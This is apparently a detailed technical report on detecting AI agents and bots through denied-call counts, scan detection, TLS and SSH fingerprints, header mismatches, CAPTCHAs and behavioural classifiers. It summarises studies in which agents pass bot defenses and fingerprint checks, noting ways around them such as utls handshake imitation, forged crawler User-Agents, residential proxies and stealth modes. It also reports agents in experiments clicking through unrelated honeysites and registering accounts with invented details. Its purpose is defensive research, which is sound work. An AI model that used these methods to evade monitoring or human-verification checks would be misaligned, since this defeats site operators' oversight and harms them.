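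Counting denied calls per credential has an advantage over counting failed connections per address, since an attacker who spreads the calls over 50 machines still adds to one total. Counting each type of call only once also prevents a broken deployment script from raising an alarm by repeating the same refused request. An agent could avoid many refusals by first reading the policy that lists the credential's permissions, but the credential may not allow it to read that policy. Tracking denied calls by credential matters in practice because the agent in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, harvested cloud credentials. It did so in the course of about 17,600 actions that investigators reconstructed, according to the security company Elastic.

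No published test appears to measure how well counts of 404s or denied cloud calls detect agents. The nearest evidence on web errors comes from *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026), which ran eight models five times on each of 14 simulated hacking tasks. In one task, a server returned errors for too many requests (code 429) or refused access (code 403). A stealthy agent would slow down at this point, while a reckless one would continue at full speed.

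No model both solved the task and stayed stealthy in more than 54% of runs. That figure covers all 14 tasks, many of which concern other mistakes, such as leaking a stolen password or deleting data, so it isn't a failure rate for web errors. The prompts also didn't ask for stealth, and three language models judged the runs from full records of the agents' commands, which contain much more information than a defender would get from counting errors.

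### Agents on monitored networks

A direct test would have agents carry out reconnaissance on a network monitored by Snort, Zeek or Suricata (another open-source intrusion detection system), and count how many addresses they reached before the scan rules raised an alarm. No such measurement seems to exist for 2025 or 2026, although several experiments come close.

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) ran 20 attacks on two simulated networks defended by other AI agents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 carried out every attack, with instructions to imitate one of five hacking groups linked to governments. In all 20 runs it began with network scanning, a search for services and password guessing, even when the group it was imitating was known for stealth. The defenders usually detected the attacker through its scans and failed logins. Detection took between 8 minutes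 and about two hours in the 13 runs with a recorded time.

The detection times show that at least one capable model, left to choose its own methods, scans noisily instead of relying on what it can read. They don't measure how quickly a failure counter would have raised an alert, because the alerts came mainly from Wazuh, which collects logs from the machines on a network, and the AI defenders had to notice and act on them.

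The outcomes on the two networks differed, consistent with the arithmetic above. On the military network, barriers between its parts stopped the attackers from moving further, and they began scanning repetitively. On the enterprise network, attackers in 8 of 10 runs found working credentials for Velociraptor, a tool that administrators use to manage many machines at once. An agent with that access doesn't need to guess addresses. The attackers sent commands through the tool over a trusted channel, and network monitoring could not distinguish those commands from ordinary administration.

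Even the repetitive scanning might produce fewer counted failures than expected, because the threshold random walk counts each address only once. An agent that scans the same ten dead addresses all afternoon adds only ten failures. ProjectDiscovery's *Watching Agents Work* describes an agent that read the right hostname in a configuration file and then sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong one. A detector that counts only first contacts would record at most one event. A plain count of errors would record all 24 if each request failed, but it would also flag a harmless program stuck in the same loop.

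In *GridStratLLM*, Kellerer and Hagenmeyer (2026) used language models to plan attacks on a laboratory copy of a small power grid, in a setup that included Zeek. They gave the attacker the network's layout and left out reconnaissance, so the experiment can't test failure counting. It does suggest a useful alternative for networks that seldom change, where industrial monitors can list the normal connections and flag any new one, whether or not it succeeds. That rule would catch a well-informed agent that makes a new connection, but it also produces many false positives during maintenance. Kellerer and Hagenmeyer's attacker took advantage of maintenance by making its first connection then, when the monitor was learning new connections as normal.

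In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), human testers and AI agents attacked a live enterprise network whose IT staff knew about the exercise. The staff approved flagged actions that they would otherwise have stopped, so the test can't show how far either group would have got before the staff stopped them.

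## Headers and handshakes that reveal client software

An agent that already knows its target's addresses and paths makes very few failed requests, so failure counts provide little evidence of it. Its successful requests still contain details of the program that sent them, in both the web headers and the messages that set up an encrypted connection.

### Tools that give their own names

Most tools fill in the User-Agent header truthfully unless the user changes it. For example, curl sends curl/7.88.1. A script built on Requests, a Python library, sends something like python-requests/2.23.0, and a program that uses Go's standard library sends Go-http-client/1.1.

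Attack tools often identify themselves too. sqlmap, which looks for ways to run an attacker's commands on a website's database, sends its name and version by default. Nikto, a web server scanner, used to reveal more. The 2011 configuration in Debian's *nikto.conf* has placeholders for Nikto's version, the number of the current test and the evasion techniques in use, all of which could appear in a header the scanner sent.

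Many web application firewalls, which inspect requests and block suspicious ones, use the free OWASP Core Rule Set. Its list of scanner names, reproduced in Debian's *scanners-user-agents.data*, includes sqlmap, Nikto, Masscan and Nuclei. It also includes the text "user-agent:", because badly written scripts sometimes repeat the header's name inside its value. NGINX demonstrates the rule with a single curl request whose User-Agent is set to "Nikto". The server returns a 403 error even though no scanner is involved, because the rule checks only the header.

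An attacker can easily remove a scanner's name from the User-Agent header. Debian's manual page for sqlmap lists a `--random-agent` option that replaces the default User-Agent with a randomly chosen one. Nikto now takes its User-Agent from a database and, according to Arch Linux, uses the first entry unless the user asks for a random one. Blocking these names therefore stops only people who run the tools with their default settings.

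An alert on such a name is still useful because ordinary visitors don't send "sqlmap" in a header. Elastic's *Web Server Suspicious User Agent Requests* narrows the alert by requiring more than 50 events and more than 10 different URLs from one source. But an agent that runs sqlmap can avoid both versions of the rule by adding one option.

### Inside a TLS Client Hello

Changing the User-Agent leaves the client's encryption software as it was. TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, begins with an exchange that anyone on the network path can read:

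1. The client opens a TCP connection and sends a message called a Client Hello. It can't encrypt this message because the two sides haven't agreed on a key yet.
2. The Client Hello gives the TLS version and the client's cipher suites, which are combinations of encryption algorithms. Each suite has a standard number, and the client lists them in order of preference.
3. The client adds extensions, which are optional requests and settings. One names the website it wants, since a server may host many. Another, called ALPN, proposes the protocol to use once encryption starts, such as HTTP/2. Others list the signature algorithms and elliptic curves (a kind of mathematics for agreeing on keys) that the client accepts.
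4. The server chooses from these lists and replies with a Server Hello.
5. Both sides work out the keys and encrypt the web request, including its User-Agent.

Users rarely choose these settings. They come from the TLS library the programmer used, and libraries differ in which algorithms they support and the order in which they list them. A network sensor can read the Client Hello but not the User-Agent, while the web server, or a proxy that decrypts the traffic, can read both.

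### How JA3 summarises it

Researchers at Salesforce released JA3 in 2017 to turn a Client Hello into a short code that defenders could search for and share. Althouse, in *TLS Fingerprinting with JA3 and JA3S*, explains the method with an example that has these five fields:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 769 | TLS 1.0 |
| Cipher suites | 47-53-5-10-49161-49162-49171-49172-50-56-19-4 | Twelve suites, in the client's order |
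| Extensions | 0-10-11 | Website name, elliptic curves, curve formats |
| Elliptic curves | 23-24-25 | Three curves |
| Curve formats | 0 | The standard uncompressed format |

JA3 joins the fields with commas and applies MD5, a function that turns text of any length into 32 characters. The result here is ada70206e40642a3e4461f35503241d5. Any change to the fields or their order gives an entirely different code.

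Chrome adds random placeholder values to its handshake, under a scheme called GREASE, to help ensure that servers ignore options they don't recognise. JA3 leaves these values out because they would make Chrome's fingerprint keep changing even when the software hadn't.

In January 2023, Chrome's JA3 code started changing anyway, because the browser began to put its extensions in a random order for each connection. A client with the three extensions in the table could send them in six orders, producing six JA3 codes. Chrome has far more extensions, and *Examining Chrome's TLS ClientHello Permutation*, by Foote, Kumar and Woodson, puts the number of possible orders at nearly 15 factorial, or about a trillion. Practically every connection therefore has its own JA3 code. On the network of Fastly, their employer, the share of Chrome clients with the browser's usual code dropped sharply from January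 20.

Bocharov and Martinetti, in *Advancing Threat Intelligence*, describe the shuffling as partly an attempt to disrupt JA3. Adrian (2022) gives a different reason in *Intent to Ship*. If Chrome always used the same order, server programmers might rely on it, and their servers could fail when Chrome later changed its handshake. The shuffling weakened JA3 detection either way, but by Adrian's explanation this was a side effect, much like ZMap's change to its address order.

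### How JA4 answers the shuffling

JA4, which the company FoxIO released in September 2023, sorts the cipher suites and extensions before computing its codes, so Chrome's random order no longer matters. It also leaves part of the result readable. The table decodes the JA4 that Bocharov and Martinetti give for Chrome on Linux, t13d1516h2_8daaf6152771_02713d6af862, next to one that is typical of programs written in Go:

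| Part | Chrome | Go program | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | t | t | TLS over TCP |
| Version | 13 | 13 | TLS 1.3 |
| Website name | d | d | The client names the site it wants |
| Cipher suites | 15 | 19 | How many it offers |
| Extensions | 16 | 09 | How many it sends |
| ALPN | h2 | 00 | HTTP/2 for Chrome, no value for Go |
| Second section | 8daaf6152771 | 9dc949149365 | Code for the sorted cipher suites |
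| Third section | 02713d6af862 | 97f8aa674fd9 | Code for the sorted extensions and the signature algorithms |

According to Peakhour, a web security company, each of JA4's two codes is the first 12 characters of a SHA-256 hash, a newer relative of MD5. JA4 ignores GREASE values and keeps the signature algorithms in the client's order. It leaves the website name and ALPN extensions out of the second code because the fingerprint's first section already covers them.

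JA4's separate sections help when only part of a handshake changes. APNIC's *JA4+ network fingerprinting* (2023) describes a scanner that kept changing the single cipher suite it offered. Each change produced an unrelated JA3 fingerprint but changed only the middle section of the JA4 fingerprint, so GreyNoise, a company that records internet scanning, could follow the scanner by the first and last sections.

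Sorting the extensions discards their original order. Stamus Networks, another security company, points out that many programs don't shuffle their extensions, so the order helps tell those programs apart. Peakhour graphed its own traffic and found that sorting made little difference to the number of distinct fingerprints. They can both be right, because sorting gives the same fingerprint to programs that differ only in extension order, but there may be few such programs.

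A more serious weakness of both JA4 and JA3 is that programs built on the same library look alike. In the table, APNIC lists the Go fingerprint for both Sliver, a remote-control tool that attackers use, and Addigy, a product that companies use to manage Apple devices. A firewall rule against that fingerprint would block both.

The server's reply can separate programs that send the same client handshake. JA3S and JA4S summarise this reply, the Server Hello, and Sliver's server answers the shared handshake differently from Addigy's. Althouse describes penetration testers whose malware had the same JA3 as any Python program. Defenders recognised it by combining the client's fingerprint with the server's, which still worked after the testers moved to a new hosting provider, domain and certificate. This method works when malware on a company's machine connects to the attacker's server, but it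 adds nothing when an agent attacks the company's website, because the server there belongs to the defender.

### The same idea for SSH

SSH clients also begin a connection with an identification string, such as SSH-2.0-OpenSSH_7.6, which SANS Internet Storm Center compares to a User-Agent. The client then sends lists of the algorithms it supports, still unencrypted. HASSH, another Salesforce method, takes the lists for key exchange, encryption, message authentication (which detects tampering) and compression, joins them with semicolons and hashes the result with MD5.

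Reardon's *Open Sourcing HASSH* gives the code b5752e36ba6c5979a575e43178908adf for Paramiko 2.4.1, a Python library for SSH, and 06046964c022c6407d15a27b12a6a4fb for OpenSSH 7.6. HASSH omits a fifth list, the algorithms for checking the server's identity. After connecting to a server once, some clients put its known algorithm first, so including that list would give such a client different codes before and after its first visit.

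HASSH has the same difficulty with shared code. Many versions of WinSCP, a file transfer program, have the same HASSH as PuTTY, a terminal program from the same family.

JA4SSH measures the sizes of packets during an SSH session. When a person types into a remote terminal, each keystroke normally travels in its own small packet, and the server sends back another to display it. APNIC gives the size of these packets as 36 bytes for one common cipher. Neither a harness nor a script that sends a complete command at once will produce this exchange, so the measurement can distinguish typing from automation but can't identify the kind of automation.

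### Comparing the claim with the handshake

The mismatch test compares a client's User-Agent with its TLS handshake. A defender looks up which handshakes the claimed software can produce, then checks whether the client's handshake is one of them. If a client claims to be Firefox but opens TLS the way Go's library does, its User-Agent is false. The defender can detect this without having seen that bot before.

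Li, Amin Azad and colleagues, in *Good Bot, Bad Bot* (2021), tried this on a large scale with 100 honeysites, working websites that exist only to attract and record bots. They installed five common web applications, including WordPress and Joomla, on domains that nobody had registered before. They never advertised the sites, so they could treat every visitor as a bot without needing a bot detector. From January 24 to August 24, 2020, the sites received 26.4 million requests from 287,017 addresses.

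About 10.2 million encrypted requests produced only 558 different TLS fingerprints. The researchers ran common browsers and tools to learn their fingerprints. To check for Chrome, they looked for GREASE, the random values Chrome had been sending in its TLS handshake since version 55. A client that claimed to be a current Chrome but sent none was misidentifying itself.

| Claimed browser | Clients | False claims | What the false ones mostly were |
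|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 12,148 | 10,041 (82.7%) | curl and wget, another command-line tool |
| Firefox | 18,085 | 17,819 (98.5%) | Go's web library, then libwww-perl, a Perl library |

The paper reports that, overall, 86.2% of the bots claiming to be one of these browsers did so falsely, but its counts (27,860 out of 30,233) give 92.2%. By either figure, the great majority were simple programs.

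Some bots' false User-Agents could be detected without TLS analysis. A few bots misspelled the header name as "userAgent", so their library sent both that header, which listed Firefox on Windows, and its default User-Agent, python-requests/2.23.0. Header order exposed others, because curl and wget each keep a consistent order across versions. Forty-four addresses used more than 50 User-Agents each, but their headers and handshakes traced back to one or two tools.

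The test also confirmed when clients identified themselves truthfully. Of 28,011 encrypted requests labeled as Googlebot, 27,833 had the right fingerprint. The other 178 failed both the fingerprint test and a check of where they came from.

These results don't give a false positive rate, because no ordinary users visited the honeysites. On a normal website, most clients that claim to be Chrome are Chrome, and some of these genuine clients will fail the test. Many companies route staff traffic through a proxy that decrypts and inspects it, so the website receives the real User-Agent of the employee's browser with the proxy's handshake. Li and colleagues mention that earlier researchers used this mismatch to find such proxies.

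Browser updates cause errors too. Bocharov and Martinetti report that customers of Cloudflare, the web security company where they work, blocked unfamiliar JA3 codes that turned out to belong to new browser releases. Cloudflare now shows customers the share of requests with a given JA4 fingerprint that had a browser's User-Agent over the past hour. In their example, the share for Chrome's fingerprint is 94.2%. A similar share for a new fingerprint gives a defender some reason to suspect a browser update before a bot.

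### A script that called itself GrokBot

*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot*, by Bob Rudis (hrbrmstr, 2026), describes a forgery with many more names. The honeypots offered files that looked like a developer's saved settings and contained canary credentials for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Over six days from August 29, 2026, what appears to be one script collected more than 50 sets of these credentials using six Google Cloud addresses.

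In each run, the script checked a list of places where developers keep keys, including the settings files of AI coding tools, while rotating through 43 to 473 forged User-Agents. Many used the names of AI companies' crawlers, such as GPTBot, ClaudeBot, PerplexityBot and xAI's GrokBot, and the rest imitated old desktop and mobile browsers. hrbrmstr thinks the rotation was meant to make one scan look like many unrelated visitors and to get into sites that let known crawlers through.

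The forged crawler names fail a reverse DNS lookup, which finds the domain name attached to an address. The lookup returned googleusercontent.com, the domain Google gives to machines that its cloud customers rent, while the real GrokBot uses addresses that xAI publishes. If a company identifies its crawler by domain name instead, the defender should also look up the returned name and confirm that it resolves to the same address, because whoever controls an address can attach any name to it.

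On August 29, a machine in Tokyo tried its stolen credentials within ten seconds. It made 19 requests to Amazon Bedrock, which sells access to AI models, and asked for the cheapest model in Amazon's Nova family. Amazon refused them all because the canary credentials permitted nothing. The requests had Go's default User-Agent, Go-http-client/1.1, although the machine had posed as GrokBot when it stole the keys.

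AI was both what the attacker was after and what it posed as, but nothing in this case points to an AI operator. The repeated pattern and fixed list of paths suggest an ordinary script, although a person or a model could have written it. A count of AI attacks based on the names in User-Agent headers would have included this one, possibly several times under different companies. hrbrmstr cannot tell whether the six machines belonged to one person or to several who shared the tool.

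The case also undermines an assumption in *Good Bot, Bad Bot*. Li and colleagues labelled each TLS fingerprint they couldn't reproduce with the name that most clients using it gave, assuming that one crawler has no reason to impersonate another. That was reasonable in 2020, when bot defenses treated curl and Python alike. Some sites now admit certain AI crawlers and refuse other bots, so a script has a reason to use a crawler's name, and labels chosen by majority could be wrong.

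### When an agent chooses the client

An agent that runs curl or a short Python script with default settings passes the mismatch test because it correctly identifies its client software. In the honeypot run with Kimi-K3, the curl 7.88.1 label was accurate, and a TLS fingerprint would only have confirmed it.

Ordinary scripts share these defaults. The Core Rule Set lists general-purpose libraries and scanners in separate files. Debian's *scripting-user-agents.data* reproduces the library file, which includes libwww-perl and Python. Firewall operators can therefore block scanners without blocking the monitoring services and customers' programs that rely on those libraries.

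Default headers and handshakes, like Nmap's mark on an office laptop, are more informative where few programs have a reason to show them. For example, APNIC suggests that a Python fingerprint would be worth investigating on a network that contains only Exchange mail servers.

Adapting to a block can make an agent easier to catch. If a website returns a 403 error to a script that uses python-requests, the obvious fix is to copy Chrome's User-Agent into the script and try again. This gets past a rule that checks only the header, but the script now identifies itself as Chrome while its handshake is still that of python-requests. The agent has moved from the large group of scripts that identify themselves accurately to the smaller group of clients with a false User-Agent. The site can accept the second request and quietly record the mismatch. Fayolle and colleagues saw a similar effect in web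 agents, whose stealth features often made them easier to detect.

An agent that writes its own client can still be fingerprinted by default, because a new Python or Go program normally leaves encryption to an existing library, which sends its usual Client Hello. To look like Chrome, the agent needs software made for imitation. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) mentions one such library, utls, which can reproduce any Client Hello. It is public, so an agent that suspects TLS fingerprinting can install it and pass the test.

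The defender can then compare other layers, such as the connection settings that an HTTP/2 client sends first, which also differ between programs. A client imitating Chrome has to match these settings as well as the headers and their order, and keep up when Chrome changes. A model can probably do much of this work quickly once the detail that exposed the imitation is identified.

Agents may also show several genuine fingerprints as they move from curl to Python to a scanner written in Go. This was uncommon among bots in 2020. In the honeysite study, 1,396 (3.2%) of the 43,985 addresses with a TLS fingerprint had more than one set of fingerprints. Several tools used in quick succession from one address might therefore suggest an operator who changes methods, but this would fit a person working by hand equally well. Office staff sharing one address could also produce the same mixture.

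The mismatch test usually won't detect an agent that drives a real browser, because Chrome supplies both the header and the handshake. One exception is the web agent AutoGen, whose User-Agents Kang and colleagues found to be inconsistent. To detect the others, the defender has to examine the browser itself or how the agent operates it.

For SSH, comparing a connection with the defender's own records is more promising. Companies often give private keys to automation systems that log in to many servers, and each system normally connects with the same client software. Reardon suggests raising an alert when such a key is used with a different HASSH. If the automation system uses OpenSSH, an agent that steals its key and connects with Paramiko would trigger the alert, even if Paramiko identifies itself truthfully. The rule would miss an agent that takes over the automation system and logs in from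 there with the system's usual client.

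## Browser checks, CAPTCHAs and other challenges

To catch an agent that drives an ordinary copy of Chrome, a website has to examine the browser from the inside, watch how the visitor uses the page, look up the visitor's IP address, or require the visitor to complete a task before entering. Website owners adopted these checks to stop scripts, and each relies on an assumption about scripts that may not be true of agents.

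### Traces of automation in the browser

A browser controlled by a framework such as Playwright normally sets a property called navigator.webdriver to true, and JavaScript on any page can read it. Checking this flag assumes that a bot's operator uses a standard framework and doesn't change the flag, which is often true. Fayolle and colleagues could still detect Playwright and two similar frameworks, Selenium and Puppeteer, mainly through well-known signs like this one. But Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's web agent, is an extension in the user's own browser and needs no framework. Zychlinski (2025) points out in *A Whole New World* that a page can look for such an extension directly, through its ID or the files it loads.

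Pages can also read the screen size, time zone, fonts, number of processor cores and dozens of other attributes, which together form a browser fingerprint. Fingerprinting relies on bots either running on servers that look unlike a personal computer or making mistakes when they imitate one. ChatGPT Agent, which runs in OpenAI's cloud, does both. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) recorded it on a machine with 13 processor cores and a single font, Calibri. The agent sometimes identified itself as a Mac but pasted text with Ctrl+V instead of Cmd+V, the Mac shortcut. An agent on its operator's own laptop avoids these problems because it can report the laptop's real attributes.

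### Mouse and keyboard activity

People move the pointer across a page to reach a button, and their typing speed varies from key to key. Checks on this activity rely on bots clicking and filling in fields directly, as all seven agents that Wang and colleagues tested did. The pointer jumped to each click with no movement in between. ChatGPT Agent and two others pasted their text. Browser Use, Skyvern and Manus pressed keys, but the gaps between keystrokes averaged 1 to 10 milliseconds and were far shorter and more regular than those of the students in the same study.

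Most of these habits seem to come from the harness. Skyvern's source code sets a 10-millisecond gap between keys, and the researchers measured 9.5. For longer texts, Skyvern inserts all but the last 20 characters at once and types only those 20. A developer could add pointer movement and irregular pauses without changing the model, so these signals are useful mainly against agents whose developers have not tried to hide these habits.

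### Address reputation and residential proxies

Commercial databases record which IP addresses belong to data centers and which have a history of abuse. Blocking addresses by reputation assumes that bots run on rented servers while people connect from homes and offices. Fayolle and colleagues looked up their agents' addresses in one such database, and the results depended on how each product routes its traffic. The database labelled 88% of ChatGPT Agent's addresses as hosting infrastructure, but only 2% of those used by the cloud version of Browser Use and 1% of Skyvern's.

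Browser Use and Skyvern both advertise residential proxies, services that relay traffic through household internet connections. The website sees the household's address, and blocking it may also block the people who live there. Browser Use's visits came from 35 networks and Skyvern's from 34, so blocking one network would have stopped few of them. Agents on the researchers' machines didn't need a proxy because they used the university's addresses, which already had a good reputation.

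### CAPTCHAs and proof-of-work

A CAPTCHA is a test meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Early ones showed distorted text, and later ones used pictures, puzzles and small games. They work only if software cannot see or reason well enough to solve them, and if the visitor is the one who solves them. Long before language models, bot operators could get around them by sending the puzzles to CAPTCHA farms, where low-paid workers solved them. Advances in machine learning have since made software better at solving them too.

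Some newer CAPTCHAs usually show no puzzle. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 scores each visitor on signals such as cursor movement, cookies and browsing history. Cloudflare's Turnstile examines the browser and device in the background. These products combine the checks already described, so they rely on the same assumptions.

Proof-of-work makes the visitor's computer do a calculation before the page loads. For example, a site can send a random string and ask for a number that, when appended to the string, gives a SHA-256 hash starting with four hexadecimal zeros. Each digit has 16 possible values, so about one number in 16⁴, or 65,536, will work. The browser needs about 65,536 attempts on average, while the site can check the answer with one calculation. One visit takes little computation, but the total is large for a crawler that makes millions of visits. Proof-of-work therefore relies on bots visiting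 in bulk or being unable to run JavaScript. An agent that visits one site in a full browser can do the calculation, which takes little computation compared with running the agent's model.

### Nine protected websites

Fayolle and colleagues tested these defenses between January 28 and February 24, 2026. They built nine honeysites, each with one defense or a combination, and an unprotected site for comparison. They visited by hand 40 times and sent twelve tools:

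- three simple download programs: curl, wget and Scrapy
- three browser frameworks: Selenium, Playwright and Puppeteer
- six language-model agents: OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, ChatGPT Agent, Skyvern, Browser Use and Crawl4AI, which mainly extracts text from pages

Most agents had to get past the defense, write a short post and submit it with a code that the page generated for that visit. Crawl4AI only had to report the code. The researchers started 1,449 visits and got usable data from 1,383. Cloudflare stopped 61 of the other 66 before they reached the researchers' servers.

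Two of the defenses did very little. A robots.txt file lists pages that crawlers should avoid, and only Scrapy, which obeys such files by default, stayed away. Filtering by User-Agent also stopped only Scrapy. The table shows which tools passed the other seven:

| Tool | reCAPTCHA v3 | Prosopo | Anubis | Turnstile | Cloudflare bot blocking | Open-source combination | Cloudflare combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
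| curl, wget, Scrapy | no | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Selenium, Playwright, Puppeteer | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| OpenClaw | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Claude for Chrome, Sonnet 4.5 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Claude for Chrome, Opus 4.5 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| ChatGPT Agent | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Skyvern | no | timed out | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
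| Browser Use, local | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Browser Use, cloud | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | with one of two models |
| Browser Use, stealth | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Crawl4AI | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Crawl4AI, stealth | no | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Crawl4AI, undetected | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

Prosopo is an open-source CAPTCHA, and Anubis is an open-source proof-of-work system. The open-source combination uses both, and the Cloudflare combination uses Turnstile and Cloudflare's free bot blocking. Both combinations also include robots.txt and User-Agent filtering.

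OpenClaw passed every defense with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and Claude for Chrome did the same with Sonnet 4.5. Anubis stopped only the download programs, which cannot run JavaScript. Prosopo was the most effective single defense against the agents, because its puzzle made them work out where to click and then click there. Browser Use sometimes found the right element but failed to click it.

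Some of the failures were refusals. Claude for Chrome declined to solve the Prosopo puzzle in 20 attempts, citing rules against bypassing human-verification checks, and the researchers counted these as blocked. An attacker could choose a model that doesn't refuse, so the table probably overstates how well Prosopo would work against an intruder. Most of the models were also from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may fail less often.

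Curl got past Cloudflare's bot blocking because Cloudflare acted only on traffic from known data centers, and curl was running at a university. The same command might have been blocked if run from a rented server.

The researchers also tried a prompt that allowed agents to change their identifying details and use outside CAPTCHA solvers, but it didn't improve the overall results. Agents that got stuck sometimes behaved in ways a site owner would notice. Skyvern reloaded the page in what looked like an endless loop and tried to open an account on Prosopo's own website with invented details. ChatGPT Agent, stuck at Turnstile, went to the other honeysites and clicked buttons on them.

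### Measuring how distinctive a trait is

Getting past a defense doesn't make an agent unrecognisable. To measure how strongly a trait points to one tool, Fayolle and colleagues multiply two probabilities. For an attribute A, a value v and a tool t:

Intra(A, v, t) = P(A = v | t)

Inter(A, v, t) = 1 − P(A = v | any other tool)

V-score(A, v, t) = Intra(A, v, t) × Inter(A, v, t)

The intra-tool value shows how consistently the tool has the trait, and the inter-tool value shows how rare the trait is elsewhere. A V-score near 1 requires both. OpenClaw made 110 encrypted connections through Chrome, and its most common JA4 code appeared in 65 of them. About 12% of connections from the other tools and the human visitors had the same code:

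Intra = 65 / 110 = 0.59

Inter = 1 − 0.12 = 0.88

V-score = 0.59 × 0.88 = 0.52

ChatGPT Agent had the same code in all 65 of its connections, and no other tool had that code, so its V-score was 1.

The score depends heavily on the comparison group. OpenClaw's JA4 code also appeared in 9 of the 20 human visits with Chrome, but these visits were a tiny part of the data. If the comparison included only those 20 visits, the inter-tool value would drop to 0.55 and the V-score to about 0.32. The code would therefore be poor evidence of an agent on a normal website, where most Chrome users are people.

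### Shared handshakes, different browsers

OpenClaw was not the only agent with this advantage. Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI and the local version of Browser Use also shared their main JA4 codes with people using Chrome. Other layers of information still set them apart. To measure how much each layer contributed, Fayolle and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees, on 80% of the visits and tested it on the rest. Averaged over ten runs, it identified the visitor correctly at these rates:

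| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| JA4 code | 45.4% |
| Address and network provider | 59.6% |
| Both of these | 80.6% |
| Browser attributes and request headers | 93.1% |
| All layers | 99.3% |

Most of the useful information came from the browser. For example, the local Browser Use agent refused most permissions that a page can query, such as access to the microphone, while ordinary Chrome left them for the user to decide. This test excluded the download programs because they have no browser to examine.

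Some of the accuracy may come from the test setup. The human visits and the local agents used the same two Linux machines, but the most distinctive screen size was 2560 by 1440 pixels for the human visits and 1920 by 1080 for OpenClaw. That difference could reflect which monitor was connected. A classifier that relied on it would do well in the test but fail on other people's computers.

The finding about stealth modes is more likely to hold elsewhere, because it concerns contradictions the software itself creates. Crawl4AI's stealth mode sent a User-Agent for a much older Chrome and a made-up referring website, and it gave the state of its notification permission as "default", which isn't one of the standard values. Browser Use's stealth mode used data-center addresses instead of residential proxies for 98% of its visits. Both modes failed reCAPTCHA v3, which the normal versions had passed.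 But Crawl4AI's "undetected" mode, which changes the browser more deeply, passed the Cloudflare combination that stopped the normal version.

A site may recognise an agent and still let it through. The researchers' pages collected enough data to identify all six agents, including those that passed every defense. The commercial products either didn't use the same details or didn't treat them as grounds for blocking.

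### Adding behavior to the fingerprint

Wang and colleagues collected far more data on how visitors use a page. Seven agents each made 1,000 visits to a test site to book a flight, shop or reply in a forum. The agents were Browser Use, Skyvern, Claude for Chrome, ChatGPT Agent, Manus and two AI browsers, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. Fifty-six students did the same tasks on their own computers, for a total of 546 sessions.

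The study reports F1 scores, which combine the share of visits labelled as a given agent that really came from it and the share of that agent's visits that received the label. A perfect classifier scores 1. Browser attributes alone gave 0.82, because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome had identical fingerprints when they ran on the same Mac. Typing, scrolling and mouse activity gave 0.9994, and all the features together gave 1.

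When the classifier was tested on a task it had not seen in training, the behavioral score dropped sharply, to between 0.63 and 0.80 depending on the task. Adding browser attributes brought it back to between 0.93 and 0.97. But the agents ran on the same machines in training and testing, and the researchers found that the browser attributes largely reflected those machines. The recovery could therefore be smaller for agents on unfamiliar computers.

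A perfect score is also weaker evidence of a low false positive rate than it seems, because the test set held only about 109 human sessions, a fifth of the total. Even with no mistakes among 109 independent sessions, the true false positive rate could be as high as 2.7% at the usual 95% confidence level. On a site with 100,000 human visits a day, that would mean up to 2,700 false alarms a day. The sessions were also not fully independent, since each student contributed several.

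For comparison, the researchers turned on Cloudflare's free AI bot controls. Only Manus failed to complete the tasks. Cloudflare lists Manus as a verified bot, so it probably recognised Manus because the agent identifies itself. The experimental classifier needed about a minute of activity to perform best when it used both kinds of information, and about three minutes with behavior alone.

Kang and colleagues combined browser behavior with request timing, TLS and headers. They ran six agents 30 times each: AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern with GPT-5.4-mini, and the computer-use systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with newer models. They compared these agents with 30 people and three conventional crawlers. One of the small traps on the pages was a button that appeared only when the pointer was over a panel, and only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked it.

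Headers exposed some of the agents. In 89% of its requests, Browser Use sent header combinations that a real browser would not produce. For example, a request for an image inside a page should not have a header indicating that no page led to it. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents looked almost the same at the network level, and all three identified themselves as "headless" Chrome, which runs without a visible window. The researchers suggest that the three may share infrastructure, but the agents may simply have run in similar browsers during the test.

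Request timing alone identified 85.7% of visitors, headers 82.0% and TLS 76.7%. Behavioral data identified all agents and people, with or without the other layers. The crawlers produced no behavioral data because they don't run JavaScript, but their network traits were easy to recognise. After three requests, the combined classifier had an F1 score of just over 0.6, so a site that blocked agents that early would make many mistakes.

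All 30 people used the researchers' laptop, which protected their privacy but left the study with only one human device. The combined result remained perfect when the researchers removed many of the features that might identify a machine. The study covered only one small website and didn't include newer versions of the agents or agents that deliberately imitated people.

### Identifying the model from its actions

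These classifiers mostly identify products, which combine a model and a harness. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the model's effect by running 14 models in the same harness, Midscene.js. Each model did up to 1,050 tasks, looking up facts on Wikipedia and choosing products on Amazon. A script on each page recorded clicks, scrolls, key presses and the time of each event, and the researchers reduced every session to 41 numbers, such as the average time between clicks.

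The paper's best classifier averaged an F1 score of 73% to 79% across the 14 models, depending on the task. Random guessing would give about 7%. The headline figure of 96% is for one model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of Wikipedia questions. The most useful clues were the time before the first action and how much the pauses between actions varied. A model's ability had little to do with how recognisable it was.

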